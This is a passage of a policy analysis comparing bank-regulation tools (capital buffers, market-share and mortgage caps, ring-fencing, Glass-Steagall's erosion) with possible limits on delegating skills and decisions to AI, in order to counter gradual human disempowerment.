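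A temporary floor can therefore be enough if AI does not improve, but not if it keeps improving. Suppose regulators lift the 20% cap when the worker's skill has reached 0.55, and AI then improves to 0.8 while the worker is still delegating nearly 20%. The worker is now less skilled than the AI and over the new limit of 11%, which in this model leads to the low-skill outcome. Regulators would have to bring back a stricter cap, and tighten it again when AI reached 0.9. When Huang and Vishnoi let AI improve steadily, they found that people who would have kept their skills alongside a fixed AI could lose them. For a perfect AI the limit is zero, so no cap that allows any delegation would restore enough skill for people to do without the rule.

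A lasting penalty on delegation would change this result. Huang and Vishnoi consider adding a penalty to each delegated task, which could represent an extra approval step or a training scheme that rewards practice. Their model measures loss as the square of a result's shortfall from perfection, so a complete failure has a loss of 1 and work at skill 0.7 has a loss of 0.3², or 0.09. If delegating a task always added 0.09 to the loss, even a perfect AI would be no more attractive than an AI with a skill of 0.7. A temporary cap of 17% would then be enough for people to regain their skill and keep it. Regulators would still need one permanent rule, but it could be a penalty on delegation instead of a cap.

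### What a 20% practice rule achieves

Park and colleagues' results seem more encouraging. They simulated people working with an AI whose capability was 0.9. Average skill ended at 0.159 without a practice rule and at 0.305 with a rule requiring one AI-free day in five, which they describe as preserving 92% more capability than the baseline. Their baseline already included some forced practice, because the AI failed 5% of the time. For 20% unaided work, Huang and Vishnoi's formula gives a skill of only 0.11.

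The 92% gain is large, but it is measured from a very small number. The simulated people began with an average skill of 0.8, and with the rule they still lost over 60% of it. Park and colleagues treat 0.5 as the threshold for resilience, and only the 40% rule passed it in their tests, reaching 0.528. The simulation does not support the claim in their introduction that a 20% rule would preserve most of human capability.

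The two models also count unaided work differently. Park and colleagues assume that AI can do about 70% of tasks, so people do the other 30% themselves even without a rule. If people delegate everything they can on four days out of five, they hand over 56% of their work and do 44% unaided. Putting 44% into Huang and Vishnoi's formula, with d = 2, gives a skill of 0.28, close to the simulated 0.305. The same calculation gives the following results for the other rules.

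| Practice rule | Total unaided work if AI can do 70% of tasks | Skill from Huang and Vishnoi's formula | Skill in Park and colleagues' simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 37% | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 44% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 51% | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.53 |

Most of the disagreement about a 20% rule therefore comes from the work that AI cannot do. The close match between the models is partly coincidence. They use different equations and different rates of forgetting, and their results diverge when practice rises above 20%. Park and colleagues also simulate 100 people who differ from one another, and those who keep high skills raise the average.

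The 30% of work that AI cannot do is likely to shrink as AI improves. If AI could do 90% of tasks, one AI-free day in five would leave people doing 28% of their work unaided, and the formula gives a skill of 0.16. If AI could do everything, it gives 0.11. Park and colleagues' own equation gives a lower figure, with skill settling below 0.01 when 80% of all work is delegated and the learning and forgetting rates match their simulations. A rule written as one day in five would therefore protect less each year, even if no one relaxed it. A rule that fixed the unaided share of all work would not weaken this way, but employers would have to set aside more AI-free time as AI took on more tasks.

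It is also uncertain how much output such a rule would lose. Park and colleagues estimate a loss of about 20% on AI-free days, or 4% over a five-day week, but they do not show how they reached this figure. The loss grows as AI gets faster and better than people at a task.

One objection to floors is that people should put their time into other skills instead of practising what AI does well. Park and colleagues tested this by simulating people with two skills. When AI could do only one of them, and people spent all the time it saved on the other, their overall capability ended slightly higher than it otherwise would have. When AI could do both, both skills collapsed. The objection is therefore strongest while AI's abilities are narrow.

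Neither model includes a test of a practice rule on real workers, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. But both models support the conclusion that a small amount of practice preserves little skill when AI can do almost everything, unless people forget slowly.

### Token practice

People could meet a floor without preserving the skills that matter. Suppose half of a translator's work is routine letters and half is contracts, and a rule requires 20% of the work to be unaided. The translator could meet it by translating 40% of the letters and none of the contracts unaided. If the two skills are separate and d = 2, the formula gives a skill of 0.25 for letters and zero for contracts. If the translator spread the unaided work evenly, both skills would be 0.11. The average is slightly higher when the translator neglects contracts (0.125 against 0.11), so a test of average skill would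 not reveal the neglect.

The same weakness lets a bank give class B loans a very low weight under the output floor. Sweden and Norway dealt with it by setting floors for particular kinds of loan, and a regulator could similarly set a separate floor for each skill people would need if AI failed. The regulator would need a list of those skills, but an employer knows better than the regulator which skills belong on it and may have reasons to keep it short.

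Another remedy is to choose the practice tasks at random, as Huang and Vishnoi recommend for skill tests. If the employer used a lottery to pick which contracts the translator handled without AI, the translator could not avoid the difficult ones. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, staff could practise on randomly chosen past cases whose outcomes are known.

Practice also needs feedback. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people learn from their errors, so they improve only if someone evaluates what they did. A translator who works unaided and then lets an AI rewrite the result without showing the changes has met the requirement but learned very little. The same applies to a doctor who records an opinion before seeing the AI's answer and never finds out which was right.

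Some people would use AI during work meant to be unaided. Huang and Vishnoi consider a penalty for those who get caught. If inspectors detect half of the cases, an AI with a skill of 0.8 becomes about as attractive as one with a skill of 0.65, and the share of work that people can delegate without losing skill rises from 11% to 21%. But their penalty depends on how far the AI falls short of perfection, so it shrinks as AI improves and vanishes when AI is perfect. A fixed fine would avoid this, although inspectors may find it harder to recognise AI work as AI gets better.

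Regulators could avoid many of these problems by setting the floor on tested skill instead of hours. Airline pilots already have to pass regular simulator checks as well as make a minimum number of recent landings. Each institution would decide how much practice its staff need, and token practice would lead to failed tests, provided that examiners chose the tasks at random and tested each skill separately. Regulators would not need to know how fast people forget either, since an institution whose staff failed would have to add practice until they passed.

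## Permanent limits on size, share and activity

A minimum standard for tested skill keeps people able to do the work, but institutions could still give nearly all of the actual work to AI. If people lose influence when institutions no longer need them, regulators may also have to limit how much work institutions give to AI. Bank regulators already have permanent limits that do not change with the credit cycle, and EU law once included a buffer for risks that build up without reversing.

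### The systemic risk buffer

*Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) let each member state introduce a systemic risk buffer against "long term non-cyclical systemic or macroprudential risks". A country might want one because its banks are very large relative to its economy, or because they all lend against the same kind of property. Such risks can last for decades without a boom or a bust.

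The national authority chooses a rate of at least 1%, changes it in half-point steps, and applies it to all banks or only some of them. There is no formula for the rate. The authority has to describe the risk, explain why no other tool would deal with it, and review the buffer at least every two years. Under the 2013 directive, the authority only had to notify EU bodies of a rate up to 3%. Between 3% and 5% it had to wait for the European Commission's opinion and either comply or explain why not, and above 5% it needed the Commission's permission.

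Banks meet the buffer by funding more of their lending with shareholders' money. The small bank with $100 of risk-weighted assets needs $10.50 of capital before any other buffers, and a systemic risk buffer of 3% would raise that to $13.50. It has $12, so it would face limits on dividends and bonuses until it had saved another $1.50. The extra 3% that the three largest Dutch banks held before the pandemic was a systemic risk buffer.

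On a path that only rises, the systemic risk buffer does better than the countercyclical one, because its rate does not fall as the trend catches up with the data. But the authority has no guide to what the rate should be. The European Banking Authority judged in 2014 that the buffer was versatile and helped financial stability, but that it was unclear how to assess structural risk or which risks this buffer should cover rather than another tool. It recommended guidelines with measurable indicators.

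*Directive (EU) 2019/878 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) removed the words "long term non-cyclical". Three Commission officials, Maes, Masciantonio and Villegas Martos, explain why in *Upcoming changes to the macroprudential provisions in EU banking legislation*. Legislators wanted authorities to be able to aim the buffer at a single sector, such as home mortgages, and risk in one sector may well be cyclical. To avoid overlap, they barred authorities from using it for anything the countercyclical buffer could cover. They also barred its use against the risks that very important banks pose, because some countries had used it to get around a 2% cap on the buffer for those banks.

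The change made the buffer more precise. If an authority now sets a 3% buffer on home mortgages alone, the small bank needs only $1.50 more capital, because its mortgages count as $50 of risk-weighted assets. Authorities may still use the buffer against permanent risks, but the law no longer has a tool specifically for those risks.

Reformers want to take the systemic risk buffer further from its original purpose. According to an industry representative at a seminar summarised in Eurofi's *Macroprudential framework review* (2026), the European Central Bank proposed in December 2025 to merge it with the countercyclical buffer into one buffer that authorities would release in downturns. Only the conservation buffer and the buffers for important banks would stay permanent. Another industry speaker called the systemic risk buffer gold plating, meaning an EU addition to the international rules.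 A regulator at the seminar warned that solving a problem isn't always a good reason to end the policy that solved it.

Even in its 2013 form, the buffer only prepared banks for a permanent risk. Other rules limit the risk directly.

### A cap on market share

Since 1994, American regulators have had to refuse most interstate bank mergers that would give the buyer more than 10% of the country's deposits. Suppose deposits total $100 and a bank that holds $8 wants to buy one that holds $3. Regulators have to refuse, because the buyer would then hold 11%. The rule still allows the first bank to gain the same $3 by attracting customers.

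The cap has limited which banks the largest ones can buy, but it has not kept every bank's share below 10%. When Bank of America bought FleetBoston in 2004, the merged bank stayed just under the cap. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have since grown past it, so they cannot buy even a small healthy bank in another state. JPMorgan could buy First Republic in 2023 because the law exempts failing banks.

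A comparable rule for AI would block mergers between large AI providers. It would do little about users who all choose the same provider, as customers do when they move their deposits to the biggest bank. The international limit on large exposures is a closer model. It stops a bank from lending more than 25% of its core capital to one borrower or group, so the small bank, with $12 of capital, could lend no more than $3 to one borrower. An AI version would stop a hospital or a bank from relying on one provider for more than a set share of its critical tasks.

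The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warns that advances in AI are tying the financial system together through common technologies and providers. Cecchetti and colleagues recommend competition policy alongside changes to bank regulation. They point out that financial supervisors have no authority over the main AI developers, so a financial regulator would have to apply any limit to the banks that use AI.

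EU law comes close to such a limit but sets no number. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to assess concentration risk before they buy critical IT services, and to have a plan for leaving each provider. A firm that has done the assessment may still buy everything from one supplier. The act also gives European supervisors powers over the most important providers.

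A numerical cap would reduce the damage from a single provider's failure, but it would not limit dependence on AI, because an institution could give all its work to AI and split it equally among four providers. Cecchetti and colleagues also warn that many AI models are alike, so all four providers might make the same mistake at once.

### A cap on the flow of new risk

In June 2014 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the whole financial system, recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income make up no more than 15% of the number of new mortgages each lender issues. A £180,000 mortgage for someone who earns £40,000 is at that threshold. The committee was more concerned that indebted households cut their spending sharply after a shock, which makes the recession worse for everyone, than about lenders' losses.

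The limit did not bind most lenders. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of banks, reports in *Appendices to CP6/26* (2026) that lenders issued about 850,000 mortgages a year on average after 2014, of which about 76,000 (9%) had high ratios. The PRA counts a lender as constrained once its share of high-ratio mortgages reaches 12.5%, because most lenders kept a margin below the limit. In an average quarter, only about five lenders, with 18% of the market, were constrained.

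*Macroprudential Policy, Mortgage Cycles, and Distributional Effects* (Peydró, Rodriguez-Tous and colleagues, 2024) used the register of British mortgages to compare lenders close to the limit with others. The constrained lenders issued fewer high-ratio loans and charged more for them, with the strongest effects on borrowers with low incomes. Other lenders stepped in, but an earlier version of the study (Peydró and colleagues, 2020) describes the replacement as only partial. It also found that constrained lenders made larger loans and accepted smaller deposits. Because the rule limits the number of high-ratio loans regardless of their size, a lender that has to issue fewer has a reason to make each one bigger.

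In July 2025 the committee kept the 15% limit for the market as a whole but asked regulators to let individual lenders exceed it. The PRA immediately offered lenders a waiver, and firms with over 40% of British mortgage lending applied for it. The PRA expects most lenders that exceed 15% to settle between 17.5% and 22%.

The final policy followed in the second half of 2026. In its guidance, *The Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios* (2026), which covers lenders the PRA does not supervise, the Financial Conduct Authority confirms that both regulators will calculate the market's share every quarter. In November, *Santander raises loan-to-income ratio to six times salary* (Loc, 2026) reported that Santander had begun lending six times salary to first-time buyers earning at least £45,000, in line with Nationwide, Barclays, NatWest and HSBC.

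If the market's share of high loan-to-income lending goes over 15%, regulators can tell every lender above that share to come down. The PRA's April 2026 proposal, *High loan to income lending*, gives the example of cutting a fifth of the excess each quarter. A lender at 25%, 10 points over, would go to 23%, then 21.4%, and reach about 19% after a year. The cuts apply only to new lending, and lenders do not have to withdraw offers already made.

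The PRA admits that this design rewards lenders who move first. If one lender is at 30% and another at 18% when the order comes, cutting each lender's excess over 15% by one fifth takes them to 27% and 17.4%, so the early mover keeps most of its lead. The PRA considers this tolerable because both lenders move towards 15% within a reasonable time.

### Why a flow cap works differently for AI

An AI version of the rule would cap the share of new decisions, or newly designed jobs, that institutions hand to AI. No law anywhere appears to set such a cap.

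A limit on new mortgages eventually limits all outstanding mortgages, because old ones end. Suppose borrowers repay a tenth of all mortgages each year, lenders replace them, and 15% of the new ones have high ratios. If no mortgages had high ratios at the start, about 13% would have them after 20 years, and the share could never pass 15%.

A flow cap on automation slows the growth of AI's share of work but does not stop it, because automated tasks stay automated. Suppose people do all the tasks at first. Each year their employer reviews a tenth of the tasks they still do and may automate up to 15% of those. If it automates the full 15%, people lose 1.5% of their remaining tasks every year. AI does 26% of the tasks after 20 years and 53% after 50, and its share keeps rising even though the employer never breaks the rule.

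Regulators could fix this by making permission to automate expire. If every automated task were reviewed about every ten years, and renewals counted towards the 15%, the total would settle at 15%, as it does for mortgages. The employer would also need people who could take the task back if permission were not renewed, and a practice requirement would help with that.

Decisions would also be harder to count than mortgages. British lenders report every mortgage, yet the figures still lag changes in lending by several months. Nobody keeps a register of decisions, and an employer can describe the same work as one task or ten. A cap would be most workable where institutions already record each decision, such as on benefit claims, loan applications or insurance payments.

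An aggregate cap on the British model would also keep that model's advantage for early movers. Firms that automated fastest would use up the allowance, leaving none for later firms. Fixed caps for each firm avoid that race, but they restrict firms that could automate safely as tightly as those that could not. The British committee gave up its own firm-level cap partly for that reason.

### Separating and banning activities

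Some limits keep an activity out of certain institutions. Since 2019, ring-fencing rules have required the largest British banks to put the deposits of households and small businesses into a separate subsidiary that cannot do most kinds of investment banking. The rules first applied to banks with more than £25 billion of such deposits, a threshold the government raised to £35 billion in 2025. In the United States, the Volcker rule, part of the 2010 post-crisis reforms, bans banks from trading for their own profit. It also limits their total investment in hedge funds and private equity funds to 3% of core capital.

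Ring-fencing and the Volcker rule both changed what banks do. Matthieu Chavaz and David Elliott of the Bank of England found in *Separating retail and investment banking* (2020) that ring-fenced groups shifted towards mortgages and away from lending to large companies in wholesale markets. Households got cheaper credit, but the mortgage market became more concentrated. American banks closed or sold their trading desks before the Volcker rule took full effect. Bao, O'Hara and Zhou found in *The Volcker Rule and Corporate Bond Market Making in Times of Stress* (2018) that, as a side effect, recently downgraded bonds became harder to trade, because dealers subject to the rule pulled back and other dealers did not fully replace them.

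These studies measure the rules' effects on lending and trading. Neither rule has yet been through a banking crisis as severe as the one that prompted it, so the evidence that the rules prevent disaster is much weaker than the evidence that they change behaviour.

A ban does not require regulators to decide whether 10% or 15% is dangerous, but they do have to decide which activities to keep apart and how to define them. The Volcker rule, for example, allows banks to hold bonds to serve customers, which can look very much like betting on prices.

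### Decisions reserved to people

The AI counterpart of a ban is a rule that only people may make certain decisions. Such rules already exist in law, unlike caps on the automated share.

A California law that took effect in January 2025, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or reduce care on the ground that the care is not medically necessary. A doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision. Insurers may still use AI to sort and approve requests, which saves them time on tasks where an error would hurt patients less. There is little evidence so far on whether the law has changed the decisions patients receive.

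The EU has had a broader rule since 2018. Article 22 of its data protection regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions, including for decisions that a contract requires and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented.

Unions have obtained limits by contract. The agreement between the International Longshoremen's Association and port employers on the US East and Gulf coasts, which runs until September 2030, bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning those that work without human interaction. It allows partly automated machinery only on agreed terms. On the West Coast, the dockworkers' union accepted automation in 2008 in return for other benefits, and operators in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since built terminals with driverless vehicles.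 No East Coast port has a fully automated terminal. Land prices and cargo volumes also differ between the coasts, so the contract may not explain all of the gap.

The Californian law protects patients from bad decisions, so its main justification would weaken if AI became plainly better than doctors at judging medical necessity. The port contract protects workers' jobs and bargaining power, which matter to them however good the machines are. The gradual disempowerment argument is closer to the dockworkers' position, because it concerns whether institutions still need people.

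From that point of view, the most valuable decisions to reserve for people are those that give them power over the state. A rule that only people may make arrests or fire weapons, for example, would preserve officers' power to refuse an order. Governments have accepted the principle in one extreme case, the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control of that decision, though their statement is not a binding treaty.

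Reserving a fixed list of decisions for people also has a weakness that a share cap lacks, because AI makes it easy to create new decisions that are not on the list. If a government reserves 1,000 of its 10,000 yearly decisions for officials, people make 10% of them. If AI raises the total to 100,000 and the list stays the same, people make 1%. Whether that matters depends on which decisions are reserved, since a thousand court judgments may be more important than a million decisions about traffic-light timing. Legislators therefore have to pick the right decisions and revise the list as power shifts to others.

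### Whether resilience is a better aim

All these limits have drawbacks. The inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found polyps in about 76 more patients per 1,000 when they used AI. If the whole difference was due to AI, a rule that kept it out of half their examinations would lead them to miss polyps in about 38 more patients per 1,000. The British mortgage limit hurt low-income borrowers most. In an October 2026 letter, the government asked the Financial Policy Committee to consider how the framework could do more for home ownership (HM Treasury, *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)*, 2026).

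Permanent limits are harder to justify because regulators do not know where the danger begins, so a limit may give up benefits every year to prevent a harm that would never have happened. Some researchers therefore prefer resilience, the ability to absorb a failure and recover from it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge institutional reform. They expect AI to improve quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, institutions have time to adapt.

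Resilience also helps against many kinds of failure. An institution with a second provider, tested manual procedures and staff who know the work can cope with an outage, a cyberattack or a model that proves unreliable. A badly set cap on the delegation share helps with none of these. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that attempts to restrict who has AI can make society more fragile by leaving it dependent on a few controlled systems.

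The main reply is that resilience may wear away as people use AI. It depends partly on people who can do the work unaided, and their skill may fade as they delegate. A manual procedure that nobody has needed for ten years may exist only on paper. Managers who trust AI also see less reason to pay for backups, just as the backups become weaker. Banks have a similar problem with capital, but accountants can measure a bank's capital every quarter, while lost skill stays hidden until someone tests it.

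A second reply comes from the mortgage limit, which British regulators used to restrict household debt even though capital buffers had already made banks resilient. Those buffers absorb banks' losses, but they do not stop indebted families from cutting their spending. Similarly, trained staff can help a government through an AI outage, but they do not restore citizens' influence over a government that no longer needs their taxes. Resilience is good protection against AI failures, but gradual disempowerment concerns a world in which AI works well.

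The institutional reforms that Kapoor and colleagues argue for could partly answer this point, since they might give citizens influence that does not depend on their labour. Norway's example suggests that this is possible. The disagreement is then about whether institutions can adapt faster than their need for people declines, which neither side has measured.

The British mortgage reform combines the two aims in a way that could work for AI. The PRA proposed letting a lender exceed 15% only if its board can show that the lender could get back below it. An AI rule could likewise let an institution exceed its cap on AI use if it regularly proved, in a live exercise without AI, that it could still do the work. A lender can get back under its limit by approving fewer large loans the next quarter, but a hospital would need doctors who had kept in practice, so it would have to pay to maintain their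 skills before it could use the extra allowance.

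## How permanent limits are weakened or bypassed

British regulators relaxed their mortgage limit after eleven years, and other limits that legislators meant to last have loosened much further. Regulators usually loosened them in small steps and gave a reason for each. A limit that moves this way follows the trend it is supposed to restrain, much as the trend in the credit gap follows the data. Firms can also bypass an unchanged limit by moving the activity somewhere it does not apply.

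### The American separation of banking and securities

In June 1933, after a wave of bank failures, the US Congress separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which sell newly issued shares and bonds to investors (underwriting) and trade them (dealing). The provisions became known as the Glass-Steagall Act, after their two sponsors. J.P. Morgan & Co. had to split, and some of its partners founded Morgan Stanley to carry on the securities business. According to Maues's *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)*, the separation was not controversial at the time because people broadly believed it would make the financial system healthier.

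Pressure to loosen the 1933 Glass-Steagall Act began when banks lost customers. The act also capped the interest that banks could pay depositors. When inflation drove market rates far above these caps in the 1970s, savers moved their money to money market funds, which securities firms offered and the caps did not cover. Large companies began to borrow from investors instead of banks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* describes how banks then asked their regulators for permission to do more securities work.

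The law gave regulators room to agree because it barred banks from affiliating with a company "engaged principally" in underwriting and dealing but did not define the phrase. The Federal Reserve could have read it as "mainly" and let an affiliate earn up to about half its revenue that way. It chose a stricter reading, closer to "substantially", and in 1987 set the limit at 5% of the affiliate's revenue. It later raised the limit twice (Federal Reserve, *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies*, 1996).

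| Year | Limit on revenue from restricted securities | Most an affiliate with $90 of other revenue could earn from them |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 5% | $4.74 |
| 1989 | 10% | $10 |
| 1997 (decided in December 1996) | 25% | $30 |

An affiliate that earned $90 from unrestricted business, such as trading government bonds, could add $30 from restricted business at the 25% limit, because $30 is a quarter of $120. The allowance grew more than sixfold in ten years, although Congress never changed the phrase in the law.

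The Federal Reserve justified the last increase by citing its nine years of experience supervising these affiliates. It also argued that revenue had become a misleading measure. Since 1989 it had let affiliates handle riskier securities, which earn higher fees, so the same amount of activity produced more revenue. Of the 42 public comments, 34 supported the increase. Most of these came from banks, several of which asked for a limit of 49%. The securities industry objected that a 25% limit could let banks join with the country's largest investment banks and so make the rule meaningless.

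Courts did little to stop regulators from loosening the limits on banks. In 1971 the Supreme Court overturned a regulator's decision to let banks run investment funds, but it said that courts should respect any reasonable interpretation by the agency in charge. Regulators then explained their decisions at length, and courts upheld most of them. In 1998 the bank Citicorp and the insurer Travelers announced a merger that the law did not yet allow. In November 1999 Congress repealed the ban on banks' affiliation with securities firms, although banks themselves still may not underwrite most securities.

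Wallach (2014), in *Competing Institutional Perspectives in the Life of Glass–Steagall*, found that people at the time disagreed about what was happening to the law. Those who saw it as a wall between two industries thought it was drifting from its purpose. Regulators thought they were adapting it to new conditions, and the courts slowly came to agree with them. The same disagreement could arise over how an AI regulator interprets a word such as "oversight", unless the law defines in advance which changes count as weakening.

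Whether the loosening did any harm is still in dispute. Mahon points out in *Financial Services Modernization Act of 1999 (Gramm-Leach-Bliley)* that most big Wall Street investment banks did not use their new freedom before the crisis of 2007–2008. The repeal may have eased the crisis by letting banking groups buy the failing Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch. The Congressional Research Service considers comparisons with other countries inconclusive. Canada never separated its banks this way, and its financial system was more stable than the American one in both the 1930s and 2008.

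Congress also tightened the limits at times. It closed some loopholes in 1956 and 1970, and it restricted banks' trading again with the Volcker rule after the 2008 financial crisis. But the Volcker rule came only after the crisis had changed the politics, and gradual disempowerment might never produce a single event that does the same.

### Delays to the output floor

The output floor limits how far large banks can cut their required capital by using their own risk models. Regulators weakened it before it fully applied. The Basel Committee agreed in December 2017 that the floor would start at 50% in 2022 and reach 72.5% in 2027. In March 2020 the Committee delayed the whole timetable by a year because of the pandemic, and national authorities then added their own delays.

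The EU began phasing in its floor in January 2025. The floor is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030, with gentler treatment for some loans until the end of 2032. The bank in the Committee's example has $76 of risk-weighted assets under its own models and $140 under the standard method. A 55% floor adds only $1 to the $76, while the full floor would add $25.50.

Britain planned to start the floor in January 2025 and has postponed it three times. It is now due to begin in January 2027, at 60%. The Prudential Regulation Authority has kept 2030 as the date for the full 72.5% and has shortened the phase-in with each delay.

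American regulators proposed a 72.5% floor in 2023 and replaced that proposal in March 2026. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) notes that the largest American banks already calculate their capital requirements in two ways. They must meet the stricter result, so they have had a kind of floor for years. The new proposal would stop banks from using their own models for credit and operational risk, according to the summary in RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), which is stricter than limiting the models' effect with a floor.

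The package would still lower capital requirements. Federal Reserve staff estimated that banks would need $20–21 billion less common equity, before counting changes to stress tests and the leverage ratio, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. The board approved the package six to one. Michael Barr, who dissented, called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise". Regulators took comments until June 18, 2026, and Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* says that final rules would take effect two quarters after adoption. The full international floor will therefore not apply in the EU, Britain or the United States by the end of 2026, nine years after the agreement.

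The ESRB reports that European systemic risk buffers have declined since the pandemic, while countercyclical buffers have grown by a similar amount. Banks still need about as much capital in total, but authorities can release more of it.

### Activity that moves outside the rule

Financial firms other than banks held 51.0% of the world's financial assets at the end of 2024, or $256.8 trillion out of $503.7 trillion, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025). Their share was 42% at the end of 2008, according to the BIS's *The global picture of non-bank financial intermediation from FSB data* (2020). The two figures are not strictly comparable because the data have been revised.

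Strict bank rules explain only part of the rise. Non-banks include pension funds and insurers, and most of their customers are not avoiding any bank rule. Higher share prices also raise the total without anyone moving money, and in 2024 they accounted for over 85% of the growth in funds that hold shares. The Financial Stability Board also counts a narrower group of non-banks whose activities carry bank-like risks. This group held $76.3 trillion, about 15% of all financial assets.

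Regulators often have poor data on activity outside their rules, such as private credit, the loans that funds and other non-banks negotiate directly with companies. National authorities could identify only about $0.5 trillion of it, while commercial estimates are between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. Part of the gap arose because some authorities supplied no figures. Risk from this activity can also return to banks, which lend to non-banks and hold their deposits. The European Commission's *Macroprudential review for credit institutions* (January 2024) acknowledged that the EU still had no common macroprudential framework for non-banks.

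Activity that moves elsewhere to avoid a limit may not return when the limit is repealed. American regulators removed most of the caps on deposit interest in the 1980s, and the last one, a ban on paying interest on business checking accounts, ended in 2011. Money market funds kept growing anyway and held $12.1 trillion worldwide at the end of 2024. Through this form of hysteresis, a badly designed limit can have effects that outlast its repeal.

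An AI rule that covered only some institutions would have a similar gap. Suppose an insurer handles 1,000 claims a month and may let AI decide no more than half. It sends 400 to an outside company that the rule does not cover, and that company uses AI to decide them all. AI also decides 300 of the 600 claims the insurer keeps. The insurer reports a delegation share of 50%, but AI has decided 700 of its customers' 1,000 claims.

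Regulators could close that gap by counting every claim from the insurer's customers, whoever handles it, just as the credit-to-GDP ratio counts loans from all lenders. This would be harder for work that leaves no record of separate cases, such as research or management. AI may also help firms find gaps faster. In a 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann warn that AI is very good at finding transactions that have the same economic result as others but require less capital.

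### Recognising another country's buffer

Firms can also escape a limit by operating from abroad. If a country raises its countercyclical buffer and its own banks lend less, foreign banks could take over the lending and leave borrowers with as much debt as before.

To prevent this, the Basel Committee asks each country to apply the buffer rate of the country where the borrower is. The borrower's country sets the rate, and the bank's home authority enforces it. If the small bank with $100 of risk-weighted assets has $60 of them at home, where the rate is 1%, and $40 in a neighbouring country, where it is 2.5%, its own rate is the weighted average:

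0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 2.5% = 1.6%

The bank therefore needs $1.60 of extra capital instead of $1. Its home authority may demand more than the neighbour does, but not less. The obligation covers rates only up to 2.5%, so if the neighbour chose 4% for its own banks, other countries would not have to apply the last 1.5 points. The arrangement covers only banks, so a foreign investment fund could still lend without any buffer.

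A similar rule for AI would follow the country of the people affected. The EU's AI Act already does some of this by covering foreign providers if people use their systems' output in the EU. This approach suits uses that concern a particular person in a particular place, such as a loan application or a medical diagnosis. It would do little about a foreign manufacturer that designs cheaper products with AI and exports them. A country that capped delegation would still lose sales to that manufacturer, the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Bank regulators could agree on recognition because they had already agreed on a common buffer, but governments have no common limit on delegation to recognise.

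### The EU's postponement and the human in the loop

The EU postponed some of its most important AI rules six days before they were due to start. From August 2, 2026, the AI Act would have imposed duties such as human oversight on many systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on July 27 and moved the start to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

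Supporters of the delay had a practical argument, since the technical standards that would tell firms how to comply were not ready. A delay is also milder than a repeal, but the act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly. A later start can therefore leave more systems permanently outside the rule. The amendment that delayed the duties also banned apps that create fake nude images of people, from December 2026. Legislators tightened the law where victims were easy to identify while delaying duties aimed at less visible harms, although one amendment is thin evidence of a general pattern.

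Firms' own promises may be weaker than laws. Jón Danielsson (2025) argues in *AI and financial stability* that the promise "We will always have a human in the loop" is usually not credible as long as AI brings large savings. In his account, managers first come to trust AI on simple tasks that suit it, then give it harder ones until the institution cannot do without it, whatever its leaders intended.

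A firm can also keep the promise in name only. If a reviewer has to approve 1,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, each gets less than 29 seconds, and the reviewer can do little more than agree. "Human in the loop" then has the same weakness as "engaged principally", because a firm can satisfy the words while abandoning their purpose.

Danielsson argues from incentives and does not count how many promises were kept or broken. His claim applies best to promises that a firm can withdraw by itself. California's insurers cannot opt out of the law that allows only health professionals to deny care, and East Coast ports cannot drop the ban on full automation before their contract with the dockworkers ends in 2030. Even so, outsiders have to make breaking these limits cost more than it saves. If replacing its reviewers would save a bank $8 million a year, and inspectors would catch it one year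 in four, the fine would have to exceed $32 million. The savings will probably grow as AI improves, so a fixed fine would become a weaker deterrent.

### Safeguards against loosening and what they cost

Legislators can make a limit harder to loosen, but this also makes a mistaken limit harder to correct. The 1933 separation may have been mistaken. In 1996 the Federal Reserve cited research that found that, before the law, bonds underwritten by banks' affiliates had defaulted less often than those underwritten by investment banks, so Congress may have exaggerated the abuses it was trying to stop.

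One safeguard is to change a limit by formula, so that no official has to resist lobbying each time. Danielsson recommends this for emergency support to financial markets, using triggers that central banks announce in advance, but warns that a badly designed trigger encourages gaming. Formulas can also become inaccurate. In the early 1990s an unusual shift in interest rates reduced what affiliates earned on government bonds, so restricted securities made up a larger share of their revenue even where their activities had not changed. The Federal Reserve offered a corrected test in 1993, but by 1996 only five affiliates used it, because the systems it required were expensive. If nobody could have changed the formula, affiliates would have had to cut back for no good reason.

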